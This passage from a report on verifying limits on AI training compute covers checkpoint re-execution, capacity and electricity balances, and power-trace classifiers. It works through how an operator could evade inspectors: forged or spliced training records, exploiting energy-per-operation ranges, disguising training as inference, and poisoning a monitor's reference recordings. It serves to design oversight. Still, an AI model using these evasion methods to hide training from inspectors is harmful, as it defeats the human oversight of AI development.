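To re-execute training, inspectors load the earlier checkpoint, feed in the recorded data in the recorded order, and compare the result with the later checkpoint. The amount of computation depends on how often the team saved checkpoints. The invented run_b used 8,192 accelerators, so with hourly checkpoints, re-running one interval would take 8,192 accelerator-hours. That is 32 hours on a trusted cluster of 256 accelerators, if each runs as fast as those in the original run. Re-running 91 drawn intervals of that length would take 121 days, which is longer than the quarter under review. With a checkpoint every ten minutes, 91 intervals would take about 20 days.

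However, more frequent checkpoints need more storage. At 14 bytes per parameter, a full checkpoint of a model the size of Llama 3.1 405B takes about 5.7 terabytes. Saving one every hour for 78 days would fill more than 10,000 terabytes, and saving one every ten minutes would fill six times as much. An agreement would therefore have to say how many checkpoints operators must keep and for how long.

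The cluster is also a serious obstacle, because both sides would have to trust it. Scher and Thiergart call mutually trusted computing infrastructure "a tall order", and warn that in some futures a government might guard AI code as closely as the locations of its nuclear weapons.

### Training transcripts

Shavit's scheme adds evidence from the chips. At random moments, software built into each chip would save whatever part of the model's weights the chip held in memory, along with a hash, a short fingerprint of those weights. The operator would have to keep a training transcript for each run, with the settings, the random seed, the training data in order, and regular checkpoints. When inspectors found a saved set of weights on a chip, they would ask for the transcript of the run that produced it.

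Each set contains millions of values or more, so two different runs are extremely unlikely to produce the same set. Inspectors would re-run a few segments of the transcript to check that it was real. They could then read the size of the run and the type of data from the transcript, or have a trusted cluster do so without revealing the data.

Transcripts could also help with runs that an operator has split. Shavit suggests requiring every run to start from random weights that inspectors can regenerate from a short seed. An operator could not then pass off one long run as several short ones, because every piece after the first would start from trained weights. The rule would need an exception for honest teams that continue training an existing model.

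The operator would have to keep transcripts for small runs as well as large ones, because without one, inspectors can't tell whether a chip's saved weights came from a brief experiment or a forbidden run. Shavit expects the overhead of saving, storing and re-running to grow in proportion to the operator's total compute, and thinks operators would accept 1% much more readily than 20%.

He acknowledges that his design has unsolved problems. The central one is how to stop an operator from constructing a false transcript that leads to the real weights. The operator knows the true history and might be willing to use more computation on the forgery than on the training. Proof-of-Learning, an earlier method for proving who trained a model, also re-runs segments, and researchers have already found ways to defeat it.

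### Partial re-execution

Baker and colleagues test whether a record is faithful and whether it is unique. A record is faithful if running the declared work gives the declared result. It is unique if nobody could feasibly have produced it without doing the work. Inspectors can test faithfulness by re-running random segments. To test uniqueness, they need extra constraints, such as random starting weights and a random order of training data. They can also check whether each checkpoint has memorized its most recent training data, as real models tend to.

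Checking only random segments would miss some forgeries. In one attack, the operator joins records from different runs and presents them as a single run. Every segment reproduces correctly except those containing a join, and a random sample is unlikely to include one. Baker and colleagues therefore recommend running tests that need little compute on all segments. In another attack, the "training" program copies finished weights that the operator has hidden in the data. Rerunning the program would give the right result every time, so inspectors would also have to examine the code.

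Partial re-execution also works for other jobs. For inference, inspectors can re-run a sample of prompts and compare the answers. Results may differ slightly because chips round numbers and can add them in a different order, but Baker and colleagues think exact repetition is feasible. The operator would have to record the random seeds, keep prompts in their original batches and use consistent whole-number arithmetic. Scientific simulations, like training, can restart from a saved state.

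Baker and colleagues estimate that keeping prompts for later tests would add about 0.01% or less to the cost of inference. Privacy is a harder problem than cost. To protect it, they suggest deleting the data after perhaps a few days, which would leave quarterly inspectors with almost nothing to re-run. They also describe keeping only a sample. The operator would regularly send inspectors hashes of the data, and inspectors would choose which items it must store. That would suit quarterly visits better, although an operator who sees the choices as they are made might adjust its work in response.

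### SciCheck's experiments

*SciCheck* (Nguyen, Dagher and colleagues, 2026) tested random re-execution on small models. The system is for scientists who want to check each other's training runs. The scientist being checked saves the weights at the start and end of every 50-step segment, along with the batches of data used. After each epoch, or pass through the data, the scientist commits to those files. The verifier then picks segments to re-run, using random numbers generated after the commitment.

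For each segment, the verifier computes an error by dividing the distance between the new result and the committed one by the distance the weights moved during the segment. The error should be close to zero if the scientist ran the segment as reported, and it is 1 if the scientist skipped the segment and submitted the same checkpoint twice. To set the tolerance, the verifier re-runs segments of its own training and multiplies the largest error by ten.

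In the experiments, the verifier drew ten segments from each run. Every run with tampered gradients or corrupted data failed, because the tampering affected every segment. The runs with skipped training are closer to the case of an operator inventing work. In these runs, f is the share that the scientist skipped and q is close to 1, so the formula gives the share of forgeries that should pass.

| Share of the run skipped | Predicted to pass (at most) | Passed in the experiments |
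|---|---|---|
| 10% | 35% | 31–49% |
| 30% | 3% | 2–4% |
| 50% | 0.1% | 0% |

The highest figure, 49%, comes from an image classifier. In 21 of the 22 forgeries that passed, none of the ten draws landed on a skipped segment. In the other, one draw landed on a segment that the scientist had trained for 35 of its 50 steps. That segment's error was 0.58, within the verifier's tolerance of 0.65. Nguyen and colleagues calculate that a verifier needs 29 draws to catch 95% of runs with a tenth of the segments skipped.

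Tolerances for the image classifiers ranged from 0.05 to 0.84 because some GPU operations don't repeat exactly. The system rejected 4.4% of honest image-classifier runs. A frontier model may not have a comfortable tolerance, especially if inspectors re-ran it on a different number of chips.

Re-running the ten segments took less than 1.5 seconds. The whole procedure took 1.5 to 2.3 times as much computation as training the model again, because the verifier also trained a reference model. Inspectors could not do that much computation for a frontier run, but they might calibrate the tolerance on short segments. Committing after each epoch let the scientist delete the segments that the verifier hadn't drawn, which reduced storage by a factor of 5 to 17. Developers of large language models often go through most of their data only about once, so they would have to commit after a shorter period,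 such as a day, to reduce storage by a similar factor.

These models had at most 500,000 parameters, and Llama 3.1 405B has about 800,000 times as many. Nguyen and colleagues did not build the ledger that would hold the commitments or test the method against forgers who design records to survive re-execution. They also found a weakness in revealing a fixed number of draws gradually, because an operator who has seen all ten knows that nobody will check the rest of the run. Inspectors could instead give each segment its own small chance of selection, so that the operator never knows when the draws are over.

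### How likely a check is to work

No one appears to have published measurements of q for a real data center. The value of q would vary with the kind of work the operator claims to have done.

| Work in the record | What inspectors could test | What would lower q |
|---|---|---|
| Pretraining | Re-run a segment between checkpoints | Deleted checkpoints, or forged data and code |
| Reinforcement learning | Re-run a training step and some of the attempts | The model produces its data during the run, so the operator can't commit to it at the start |
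| Inference | Re-run sampled prompts | Deleted prompts, or answers that a cheaper program could predict |
| Scientific simulation | Restart from a saved state | No saved state, or unfamiliar code |
| Short or failed experiment | Read the configuration and log | Often no checkpoint or output |
| Idle or under repair | Read repair tickets and power measurements | Nothing to re-run |

An operator hiding a run would presumably choose a label from the lower half of the table. Inspectors could draw more records from those cells, or limit how much time an operator may claim under labels that are hard to test. They could also ask whether a claim is plausible. Baker and colleagues give the example of an implausible one, in which an AI company says it used $1 billion of compute on weather simulations.

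Tests also differ in how much effort they take. Sanborn's *Multi-Level Attributes Sampling Schemes for Material Accountancy Verification* shows how nuclear inspectors can combine measurement methods of different accuracy and effort in one sampling plan. Data center inspectors could similarly read the files for every sampled job and re-execute only some of the jobs.

More draws don't always make up for a low q. The formula assumes that each check succeeds or fails independently, but if the operator has found a way to forge records that the test can't detect, every check will fail. If inspectors think there is a 50% chance that such a forgery exists, their chance of catching the run can't rise above 50%, even with thousands of draws. They would do better to add a different kind of test.

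### When the operator can't explain a cell

Some cells will have no record even when the operator is honest. The accounting database may have dropped entries during an outage, or an administrator may have repaired a job's record and left it with a duration of zero. If 1% of cells are missing for such reasons, a sample of 91 has a 60% chance of containing at least one. If the agreement treated every unexplained cell as a violation, inspectors would regularly accuse honest operators, but if it ignored these cells, an operator could hide a run by deleting its records and claiming a database fault.

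A sensible middle course is to count an unexplained cell as time the operator might have used for a violation. If inspectors make 91 draws and find no unexplained cells and no failed checks, they can be 95% confident that such time is less than 3.25% of the quarter, provided their checks are reliable. A plan that allows one unexplained cell needs 145 draws for the same confidence. The operator has a reason to keep good records, because poor ones lead to more inspection.

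Inspectors should also check whether neighboring machines' records have gaps at the same time. If one machine has no record for an hour and its neighbors' records are complete, a fault is the likely explanation. If 1,800 machines on the same network lack records for the same three weeks, the gap is large enough to hold an entire 10^25 FLOP run, which would occupy about 400 machines continuously if spread over the whole quarter.

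Baker and colleagues describe several responses to ambiguous evidence. Inspectors could first ask for clarification, then draw more samples from the suspicious machines or period. If the evidence were still ambiguous, they could ask for more intrusive access, such as reading the code directly. In extreme cases, they could demand that the operator shut down some machines during the investigation. Baker and colleagues also suggest partial penalties, so that an operator can't build up a large violation from many small gaps that each look innocent.

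## Balancing recorded work against chip capacity and electricity

An unexplained hour on one machine could be a database fault. To judge whether a facility's unexplained hours could hide a training run, inspectors have to add them up and compare the total with what a run needs. Baker and colleagues call this compute accounting, a term Heim and colleagues had used more narrowly for estimating how much computing a customer used.

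### The capacity balance

For any period, the balance is

capacity = verified work + failed jobs + idle time + maintenance + unexplained remainder.

Inspectors calculate capacity from the chip inventory and the calendar, so it does not depend on the job records. All the other lines in the balance start as claims by the operator. Scher and Thiergart warn that it is often hard to show that the unaccounted-for remainder is too small for a violation.

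Here is an invented quarter at the illustrative facility, which has 216 million accelerator-hours to account for.

| Line | Share | Accelerator-hours | Evidence besides the scheduler's record |
|---|---|---|---|
| Verified jobs | 70% | 151.2 million | Re-execution of a sample |
| Failed jobs with little to test | 8% | 17.3 million | Error logs |
| Idle time | 15% | 32.4 million | Power readings |
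| Maintenance | 4% | 8.6 million | Repair tickets |
| Unexplained remainder | 3% | 6.5 million | None |

At 40% utilization, the remainder would be enough for about 9 × 10^24 FLOP, just under the lower limit. But if inspectors did not believe the idle entries, they would have to add them to the remainder, which would then be 18% of the quarter, or enough for 5.5 × 10^25 FLOP.

The next table shows how much hidden training other remainders would allow. An operator hiding a run has a strong reason to use its chips efficiently, so inspectors should give the last column more weight.

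| Remainder | Accelerator-hours | FLOP at 40% utilization, 16-bit | FLOP at 60% utilization, 8-bit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 2.16 million | 3.1 × 10^24 | 9.2 × 10^24 |
| 5% | 10.8 million | 1.5 × 10^25 | 4.6 × 10^25 |
| 20% | 43.2 million | 6.2 × 10^25 | 1.8 × 10^26 |

On the efficient assumptions, the remainder has to be below about 1.1% to rule out a 10^25 FLOP run and about 11% to rule out a 10^26 FLOP run. Remainders add up over time. An operator with 1% unexplained in each of four quarters would have 8.6 million unexplained accelerator-hours, enough for 1.2 × 10^25 FLOP even at 40% utilization. Inspectors would therefore have to carry each quarter's remainder forward.

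*Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (Petrie, Aarne and colleagues, 2025) proposes a secure processor beside each chip that could in principle supply work records by issuing signed receipts for the chip's work. To show that it had not trained a model above a limit, a developer would present receipts that add up to the data center's total capacity and show that none of the work contributed to such a run. The processor could also confirm that a chip was idle or offline, which ordinary job records can't do.

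### How small an honest remainder could be

Idle time is the largest obstacle to keeping the remainder small. Meta's research clusters were idle for roughly 15 to 17% of the time, and around 30% of Acme's GPUs were idle at any moment. If inspectors treated all of this idle time as unexplained, an honest operator with similar clusters could not rule out even a 10^26 FLOP run under the efficient assumptions. The operator would need other evidence that the chips were idle.

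Failed jobs are easier to account for because they have records, but inspectors may not be able to re-execute all of the work. When a training job stops, the steps after its last checkpoint can't be tested because there is no later checkpoint to compare them with. Llama 3's training stopped about once every 2.8 hours. With hourly checkpoints, an average of half an hour of work before each stop would be untestable, or about 18% of the run. Ten-minute checkpoints would reduce that to about 3%.

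Even the verified work is uncertain because inspectors test only a sample. As calculated in the previous section, 91 draws without a problem would leave up to 3.25% of the quarter in doubt at 95% confidence. Reducing that to 1% would take 299 such draws.

Inspectors would also need to decide how many accelerator-hours a verified job deserves. An operator could make a declared job look slower than it was and use the spare time for something else. To prevent this, Baker and colleagues suggest assuming that declared jobs ran efficiently:

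hours accounted for = declared operations ÷ (peak operations per hour × achievable utilization).

This rule would treat some honest operators harshly. Training Llama 3.1 405B took 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP and 30.84 million accelerator-hours. If inspectors assumed 43% utilization, the highest figure Meta reported for a stage of the run, they would credit only 24.8 million hours, and the other 6 million, about a fifth of the total, would look unexplained. If they assumed 38%, the lowest figure Meta reported, about 9% of the hours would look unexplained. If verified jobs made up 70% of the illustrative facility's quarter and had similar gaps, those gaps alone would leave 6 to 14% of the quarter unexplained.

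Baker and colleagues acknowledge this problem and propose estimating the utilization that operators can achieve in practice and helping inefficient operators reach it. Inspectors could narrow the gap further by timing the segments they re-execute, as long as they use the same kind of chip. But a margin of 1% would still be very tight, because Llama 3's training speed varied by 1 to 2% with the time of day, as Baker and colleagues note.

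Inspectors could instead estimate how many operations the chips physically performed and compare that with the declared total. This comparison is difficult because training programs often repeat calculations when storing the earlier results would take too much memory. Training takes roughly six operations per parameter for each token, two of which make the prediction. Repeating those two would raise the physical total to eight. For a run the size of Llama 3.1 405B, that would add about 1.3 × 10^25 operations. An operator that claimed to have recomputed everything, but actually stored the results, could use those operations for a hidden run above the lower limit.

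Scher and Thiergart also identify recomputation as a gap that an operator might exploit. Baker and colleagues suggest capping the ratio of physical to declared operations. The strictest cap would ban recomputation, which would make training substantially less efficient. Inference normally involves no recomputation, so this kind of accounting suits it better.

Inspectors could subtract some accelerator-hours from the balance without checking the work. Scher and Thiergart propose dividing chips into pods of perhaps 128, with fast connections inside each pod and very slow ones to the outside. The pods could still run models that answer text questions, but the connections between pods would be too slow for them to share a large training run. At 40% utilization, 128 of the illustrative facility's accelerators could perform about 4 × 10^23 FLOP in a quarter, so one pod would need more than six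 years to reach 10^25. The restriction could also prevent permitted work, such as serving models that handle images or video.

On these figures, an honest operator probably couldn't get the remainder down to 1% and might struggle to reach 5%. A remainder of 5 to 15% would rule out a hidden 10^26 FLOP run at 40% utilization, which needs 32% of the quarter. A remainder above 11% would not rule out a run of that size on the efficient assumptions. Capacity accounting alone could not verify a 10^25 FLOP limit at a site of this size.

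Nuclear inspectors have a similar problem with large plants. They calculate material unaccounted for by adding receipts to the opening stock, then subtracting shipments and the closing stock. The result is rarely zero, because measurements have errors and some material stays in pipes and equipment, so inspectors compare it with the error they would expect. At a plant that handled 8,000 kilograms of plutonium a year, a 1% measurement error would be 80 kilograms, ten times the 8 kilograms that the IAEA treats as a significant quantity. Nuclear inspectors can measure plutonium again if they doubt the figures, but data-center inspectors can't remeasure accelerator-hours that have already passed.

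### Adding up the electricity

Inspectors can use electricity readings to check the idle time in an operator's records. A chip uses much less power when idle than when training, so if the operator recorded work as idle time, the measured electricity use should be higher than the recorded activity would require. Petrie and Aarne consider power readings difficult to falsify without physical changes, and suggest using them to cross-check other measurements.

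The size of the excess depends partly on where the meter is. A meter on the chip's power supply measures only the chip. A meter on the server also measures ordinary processors, memory and fans. The site's main meter also includes network equipment, cooling and the energy lost in converting electricity to the servers' voltage.

*Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?* (Kimpson, Baker and Graham, 2026) provides measurements for a worked case, taken on Nvidia's A100, the generation before the H100. An idle A100 drew between 62.9 and 96.2 watts, depending on what it had just been doing. Running a layer of a real language model added about 2.5 picojoules (trillionths of a joule) per operation.

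Suppose the illustrative facility had 100,000 A100s instead. Each has a peak rate of 312 trillion 16-bit operations per second. At 40% utilization and 2.5 picojoules per operation, training adds about 312 watts to each chip's idle draw of around 80 watts. The operator declares that its chips trained models for 75% of the quarter and were idle for the rest. In the dishonest version, it also used about 22 million of the chip-hours it declared idle for a hidden run of 10^25 FLOP. The case assumes that the rest of the servers and the network use 40% as much energy as the chips do in the honest version, and that cooling and conversion add 20% to the total.

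| Energy over the quarter, in gigawatt-hours (GWh) | Honest | With hidden run |
|---|---|---|
| Idle draw of all chips | 17 | 17 |
| Declared training | 51 | 51 |
| Hidden training | 0 | 7 |
| Rest of the servers and network | 27 | 27 |
| Cooling and conversion | 19 | 20 |
| Site meter | 114 | 122 |

The hidden run raises the site's electricity reading by about 7%. If inspectors knew only that cooling and power conversion add between 15 and 25%, the total without a hidden run could be anywhere from 109 to 119 GWh, a range wider than the excess they are looking for.

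Meters closer to the chips would make the difference much clearer. In an hour recorded as idle, a chip in the hidden run would draw nearly 400 watts instead of about 80. Over the quarter, the chips' energy use during hours recorded as idle would rise from about 4 GWh to 11 GWh. Inspectors would need to know which hours the operator recorded as idle on each machine, which they can work out from the scheduler's records.

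Baker and colleagues suggest placing meters on the unit that distributes power to each server. Metering each chip would be more precise but could require changes to the server's design. Inspectors would also have to look for hidden power cables and unmetered backup generators. They could check the readings against the cooling equipment and the heat leaving the building, since almost all of the electricity ends up as heat.

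An operator that expected this test would avoid running hidden work in idle hours. It could instead run it when the chips were supposed to be busy. To detect it, inspectors would have to know how much energy the declared work should have used.

### What a trusted meter can't rule out

Kimpson and colleagues examine how much computation a deceptive operator could hide from inspectors who meter its power use. They consider only the amount of computation, not whether it was training. Their analysis favors the inspectors by assuming that the operator can't forge the meter's readings, that the readings contain no noise, and that the declared work really ran. Inspectors would have to establish the last of these separately, for instance by re-executing the work.

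Everything else is under the operator's control. The total energy is

E = (r_d × C_d) + (r_h × C_h) + E_0,

where C_d and C_h are the numbers of declared and hidden operations, r_d and r_h are the energy each kind takes per operation, and E_0 is the energy for everything else, such as idle draw. The meter gives only E.

The energy per operation varies with how many transistors switch and at what voltage. Numbers with more bits need more switching, while multiplying by zero needs very little. Fetching data from more distant memory also takes more energy. An operator can therefore declare work that could reasonably have used a lot of energy, run it using as little energy as possible, and use the difference for something else.

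Inspectors can raise an alarm only if E is higher than any honest explanation allows. The most hidden work that would escape is

C_h = [(highest r_d − lowest r_d) × C_d + (highest E_0 − lowest E_0)] ÷ lowest r_h.

Hidden work also has to fit in the time that the declared work leaves free. Declaring more work lets the operator disguise more energy but leaves less time to use it, so the risk is greatest at some intermediate level of declared work.

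On A100s, Kimpson and colleagues found that matrix multiplication used between 0.786 and 19.5 picojoules per operation across five number formats, two memory arrangements and six kinds of data, a 25-fold range. The number format made the largest difference. For 16-bit numbers alone, the range was 1.10 to 2.19 picojoules. To measure the energy used by undeclared work, they ran a fixed amount of declared work in a ten-second window and added increasing amounts of undeclared work. Multiplying 8-bit zeros added the least energy, about 0.53 picojoules per operation. They used a slightly lower figure of 0.51 in the calculation to be conservative.

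The ratio β is the number of hidden operations divided by the number the chip could perform in the declared format if it ran at full speed for the whole period. With a trusted meter and a confirmed 16-bit format, β is 1.16 at worst, so undetected hidden work could exceed the chip's entire 16-bit capacity. This is possible because the chip's peak rate for 8-bit operations is twice its 16-bit rate. The worst case occurs when the declared work takes 42% of the 16-bit capacity.

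The figure of 1.16 is an upper bound that no real schedule may reach, because it combines the least energy-intensive declared work, the lowest idle draw and the least energy-intensive hidden work. Kimpson and colleagues therefore also built an attack. An honest run used data that took a lot of energy to process. A dishonest run did the same number of declared operations on data that took less energy, and added hidden work until its energy use was about the same. The dishonest run hid up to 0.41 of the chip's capacity without triggering the alarm, so the true worst case is between 0.41 and 1.16.

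Inspectors who know more can reduce the upper bound. Each row below adds a condition to those above it. The last column multiplies β by the quarterly capacity of 100,000 A100s (about 2.4 × 10^26 operations). These figures are illustrative and assume a separate meter for every chip.

| What inspectors know or assume | β | Hidden operations across 100,000 A100s |
|---|---|---|
| Power readings and the declared number format | 1.16 | 2.8 × 10^26 |
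| Energy of the declared work, measured by re-execution | 0.34 | 8.2 × 10^25 |
| Hidden work costs at least as much energy as the model layers tested | 0.071 | 1.7 × 10^25 |
| Chips were loaded and working, so their background draw was not that of a cold chip | 0.059 | 1.4 × 10^25 |

The reduction to 0.34 depends on inspectors knowing the chip's clock speed, because speed and voltage change together and affect the energy per operation. Kimpson and colleagues write that no method for establishing the clock speed is ready to use, and that without one β would remain at about 1. They also assume that re-execution on other hardware uses nearly the same energy per operation. They found differences of 2 to 3% among A100s but did not test other chip models. The condition on hidden work is based on only two versions of a model layer, and other useful work might take less energy.

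These results are a serious problem for the simple energy balance. In the worked case, the facility declared about 7.3 × 10^25 operations. The difference between 1.10 and 2.19 picojoules per operation amounts to 22 GWh, and uncertainty about idle draw adds 9 GWh. The hidden run needed only 7 GWh, less than either uncertainty. Even under all the conditions in the table, the scaled bound is above 10^25, but well below 10^26.

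The same formula limits hidden work more tightly for chips recorded as idle, because the operator has declared no work whose energy it can vary. Only the uncertainty about idle draw remains, which Kimpson and colleagues put at 41 watts after allowing for meter error. If hidden work used as much energy per operation as the model layers, 41 watts would support about 5% of the chip's full-speed capacity. Over the 54 million idle accelerator-hours in the worked case, this would allow about 3 × 10^24 operations, too few for a 10^25 FLOP run. The total would be about 1.6 × 10^25 at the lowest measured energy per operation, but that measurement came from operations that only multiplied zeros. Power readings could therefore support the operator's claims about idle time, even though they are a poor measure of how much work a busy chip did.

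The experiments were limited to one model of GPU and its built-in energy counter, whereas inspectors would use an outside meter that also picks up conversion losses and cooling. The researchers could not control the clock speed, so an operator who can may have more freedom than they measured. The experiments also give no bound for a whole facility with shared power and cooling. However, inspectors would probably learn more from a detailed power trace combined with a fixed schedule of declared work than from total energy, which is all the experiments used. The shape of the trace may also help them recognize training, which is a separate question from how much computing took place.

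### Who owns the readings, and how long they last

The analysis above assumes a meter that the inspectors trust. When inspectors arrive after the quarter ends, most available readings will come from meters that belong to someone else. The retention periods below are typical or assumed, except where noted.

| Meter owner | What the meter covers | Main weakness | Readings likely to exist three months later |
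|---|---|---|---|
| Operator | Chips, servers, rows of servers and cooling equipment | The operator can change the readings or the meter | Detailed data for one to two weeks in fast storage and months to years in long-term storage, in NVIDIA's reference design |
| Utility | The site's connection to the grid | Misses power generated on site and can't separate chips from cooling | Billing totals, and often readings for each hour or part of an hour |
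| Inspectors | Whatever the agreement allows | Nothing from before installation | All readings since installation, if the meter stores them |

The utility's total is a useful check on the operator's own meters because the utility usually has a financial reason to measure accurately, and the operator has a reason to complain if the bill is too high. But in an agreement between states, the utility and the operator may both answer to the government under inspection. A data center with its own gas turbines or solar panels also needs meters on those, or the total electricity recorded will be too low.

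Inspectors could compare the operator's server readings with the utility's total. The difference is the electricity used for cooling, conversion and equipment outside the servers. If the operator in the worked case removed the hidden run's 7 GWh from the server readings, the cooling and conversion share would appear to be about 29% instead of 20%. Inspectors might notice that if they knew how the cooling system normally performed, but a smaller change could be mistaken for the effect of hot weather.

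Inspectors can avoid much of this doubt by using their own meters, but both sides have to trust the meters. Baker and colleagues propose putting them in tamper-evident packaging and having inspectors read their logs on site under the owner's supervision. The owner could examine a random sample of the meters to check that they do not collect anything else. The meters could take readings continuously, or at random times and often enough that the operator could not slow its chips just before each one.

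For an inspection in April, inspectors would need meters in place before January to have their own readings for the whole first quarter. Otherwise, they would have to rely on whatever readings the operator kept to test for idle time. Monthly averages would be almost useless because they would mix busy hours with idle ones. Hourly averages for each server would be enough to compare with the scheduler's record.

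Storage costs do not justify deleting the meter readings. One reading per minute from each of the facility's 12,500 servers comes to 1.6 billion readings in a quarter. At 8 bytes each, they would fill about 13 gigabytes, far less than a checkpoint of a large model. An agreement could therefore require operators to keep the readings for years, along with records of when anyone repaired, replaced or recalibrated a meter.

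## Checking job labels against power, chip and network measurements

Energy totals can support an operator's claim that its chips were idle, but they don't show much about what busy chips were doing. Inspectors can learn more from traces, which are series of power or network traffic readings over time. Training repeats the same few operations hundreds of thousands of times, so its traces have a regular pattern that inference traces usually lack. If a job is recorded as inference but the traces from the same machines have that pattern, the label is probably wrong.

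### The rhythm of a training step

A training step begins with the forward pass, in which the model makes predictions from a batch of examples. In the backward pass, the program works out how each weight contributed to the errors, which takes about twice as much computation as the forward pass. In a large run, the machines then exchange their results, because different groups of machines have worked on different examples. Finally, the program updates the weights. Inference needs only the forward pass.

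These stages draw different amounts of power. In *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, Gargiulo and Kulp (2026) measured the current flowing into a single GPU and found that the weight update made training particularly easy to recognize. During the update, the chip mostly moves data in and out of memory instead of calculating, so its power draw dips briefly.

The exchange among machines causes a larger dip. *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* (Kimpson, Baker and Graham, 2026) describes a cycle of about one second in large runs. In the published measurements behind its model, calculation fills 55 to 80% of each step, and power then falls by about 30% while the machines synchronize. Thousands of accelerators reduce their power at the same time, so the dips add up at the site's meter. On a single A100, which has no other machines to wait for, power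 draw was about 370 watts and varied by only a few watts over the cycle.

The length of a step depends on the job. Suppose the invented job run_a, which held 4,096 accelerators, trained a model with 100 billion parameters on 4 million tokens per step. Using the usual estimate of 6 FLOP per parameter per token, each step requires 6 × 100 billion × 4 million = 2.4 × 10^18 FLOP. At 40% utilization, the accelerators perform about 1.6 × 10^18 FLOP per second, so each step lasts about 1.5 seconds. With 16 million tokens per step, it would last about 6 seconds.

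The rhythm of training also drifts, because every step waits for the slowest GPU. An overheating chip or a congested network link can slow the whole run for seconds to hours. Inference is much less regular, because a busy service adds and removes users' requests at every step, which keeps changing the amount of work. But inference can have a rhythm too, as when an operator runs a finished model over a large, fixed set of documents and repeats nearly identical batches for days.

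### Teaching a classifier to recognize training

Rahman and Tajdari ran the broadest of the experiments on real chips. They recorded 1,404 runs on nine GPU models, reading nine of Nvidia's built-in counters once a second. The counters covered power, temperature, memory use, clock speeds, how busy the chip was, and the data moving between it and the rest of the computer. Of the runs, 867 were training and 352 were inference. In the rest, the chip was idle or doing other work, such as scientific simulation, video rendering or cryptocurrency mining.

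They used the readings to build a classifier, a program that learns from labelled examples how to sort new ones. It distinguished training from everything else with 98.2% accuracy and wrongly flagged about 3% of the other work as training.

Nearly half of the training runs were disguised as other workloads. In each of five rounds, Rahman and Tajdari devised new disguises and retrained the classifier on the results. To test it on unfamiliar disguises, they left one family at a time out of its examples. On average, the classifier still recognized 95.2% of the training in the omitted family, or 92.2% when they included disguises designed with knowledge of its inner workings. It recognized only 43% of the training that used the hardest of those disguises.

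The classifier did better when training used several GPUs at once, as any large run must. In those tests, it caught at least 99.6% of the disguised training. However, the largest tests used eight GPUs in one machine, and run_a used 512 such machines.

With a 3% false-alarm rate, about 3,000 of the illustrative facility's 100,000 accelerators would look like training at any moment, even if the facility did nothing but inference. Inspectors could reduce this problem by judging a whole job instead of a few seconds of it, since a genuine chatbot service is unlikely to look like training on all of its machines for three weeks. But if the classifier misclassifies a particular kind of permitted work, it may do so every time.

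Rahman and Tajdari argue that energy use limits how well an operator can disguise training as inference. Training takes about three times as much energy as inference for the same number of tokens, so the operator can only spread that energy out or train on fewer tokens. The argument is sound, but inspectors can use it only if they know how many tokens the declared inference processed, which they can't learn from a power reading.

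A more basic weakness of chip counters is that the operator's software reads them. Gargiulo and Kulp avoided this by clamping a probe around the power cables of one Nvidia H200, a newer relative of the H100. They made 930 five-second recordings of ordinary work at 10 million samples per second, using 17 language models and 25 other programs. Their classifier separated training, inference and non-AI work with 97% accuracy on models that were not in its training data. It worked nearly as well when they kept only one sample in 256, so a much slower probe would probably be enough.

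They then made 680 recordings of training in four disguises, and again tested the classifier on each disguise after fitting it only to the others. It detected at least 99% of the training in three of the four. In the hardest disguise, which mixed small weight updates into real inference, it detected between 48 and 88%. Gargiulo and Kulp raised this to at least 98% by adding a rule that detects the dip in power during the weight update. They wrote the rule with this disguise in mind, so it may not work as well on a new one. The disguises slowed training by between 28 and 69%.

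A later test suggests that such classifiers may not work well on measurements from a different setup. In *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, Kimpson (2026) took two published classifiers from Gargiulo and Kulp and tested them on new recordings from an H200. One detected all the training run alongside inference on the same chip, but it also flagged every sample of an honest service reading its users' prompts. The other rarely made that mistake but missed all of one hidden training run. Kimpson's equipment sampled more slowly and processed the signal differently, which may account for some of the errors. Inspectors who moved a classifier from their own laboratory to an operator's site would probably face similar differences.

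### Comparing a trace with the declared work

Kimpson's own method needs no examples of training. Inspectors record the chip's current while it does the work the operator has declared, and these recordings become the reference. Later, a monitor compares the chip's current with the reference and raises an alarm if the patterns do not match. For a chatbot, the reference would include recordings of the chip processing prompts, generating answers and sitting idle.

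The experiment used 23.4 hours of recordings from one H200 running a very small language model (168 million parameters). On the test day, Kimpson hid 192 training episodes, lasting from five seconds to four minutes, inside declared inference. The recording cut four short. The monitor detected the other 188, with a median delay of 3 seconds. An earlier alarm was still active when 47 of those 188 began, so the evidence for those 47 is somewhat weaker.

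Only one false alarm occurred in 8.8 hours of declared work, but the chip was idle for almost all of that time and ran inference for less than half an hour. With so little inference time, the true false-alarm rate during inference could statistically be as high as six per hour.

The method depends heavily on the reference. If inspectors leave a kind of honest work out of it altogether, they will usually find out quickly. When Kimpson left out idle time, the monitor was in alarm for 99.97% of the chip's idle time.

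An operator could do more damage by secretly training while inspectors recorded the reference measurements. Kimpson set the alarm threshold using 340 five-second samples of declared work. Adding 18 samples of training (90 seconds) was enough to stop the monitor from detecting one form of hidden training, without causing extra alarms on honest work that might have warned inspectors. Inspectors would not have found the problem by running some training themselves as a test, because the monitor still recognized ordinary training.

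An honest mistake can have the same result. In another test, Kimpson left idle time out of the recordings used to train the monitor on normal activity, but included it when setting the threshold. The monitor then missed all 188 episodes and raised no alarms on declared work.

Kimpson therefore recommends that inspectors witness the reference recordings, spread them over several sessions, and test the monitor with training that closely resembles the declared work. The advice about sessions comes from a rough check in which the monitor, using a short reference recorded on one day, wrongly flagged 29% of the same inference on other days.

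This approach fits job records fairly well, because a record already includes a claim about what the job was. An alarm means only that the chip did something other than the declared work. The monitor was in alarm 99.8% of the time that the chip ran undeclared programs unrelated to AI. Under the test rule, an alarm would be enough to reject a label, though inspectors would still have to find out what the job really was.

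The amount of recording required may be a larger obstacle, because a commercial facility might serve dozens of models under changing demand, and inspectors would need to record all of them. Neither study that used a probe recorded reinforcement learning, in which much of the work is inference, so it is unclear how either method would classify it.

### Looking for training at the site's meter

Fitting a probe to every accelerator would be expensive. Kimpson, Baker and Graham ask whether one meter on a facility's power supply could detect training instead. Their earlier work on energy totals used measurements from real chips, but in this study they simulated a data center in which one large job, either training or inference, ran alongside several small training jobs.

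The method divides the power trace into 16-second pieces, finds the strongest rhythms in each, and looks for one that changes only gradually from piece to piece. Sonar operators use a similar technique to follow the sound of a moving vessel. When the simulated operator did not try to hide, the method detected at least 96% of training runs from five minutes of readings, with false alarms in 1% of cases. A simpler test for a fixed rhythm detected 98% of perfectly steady runs but only 23% of those with moderate drift.

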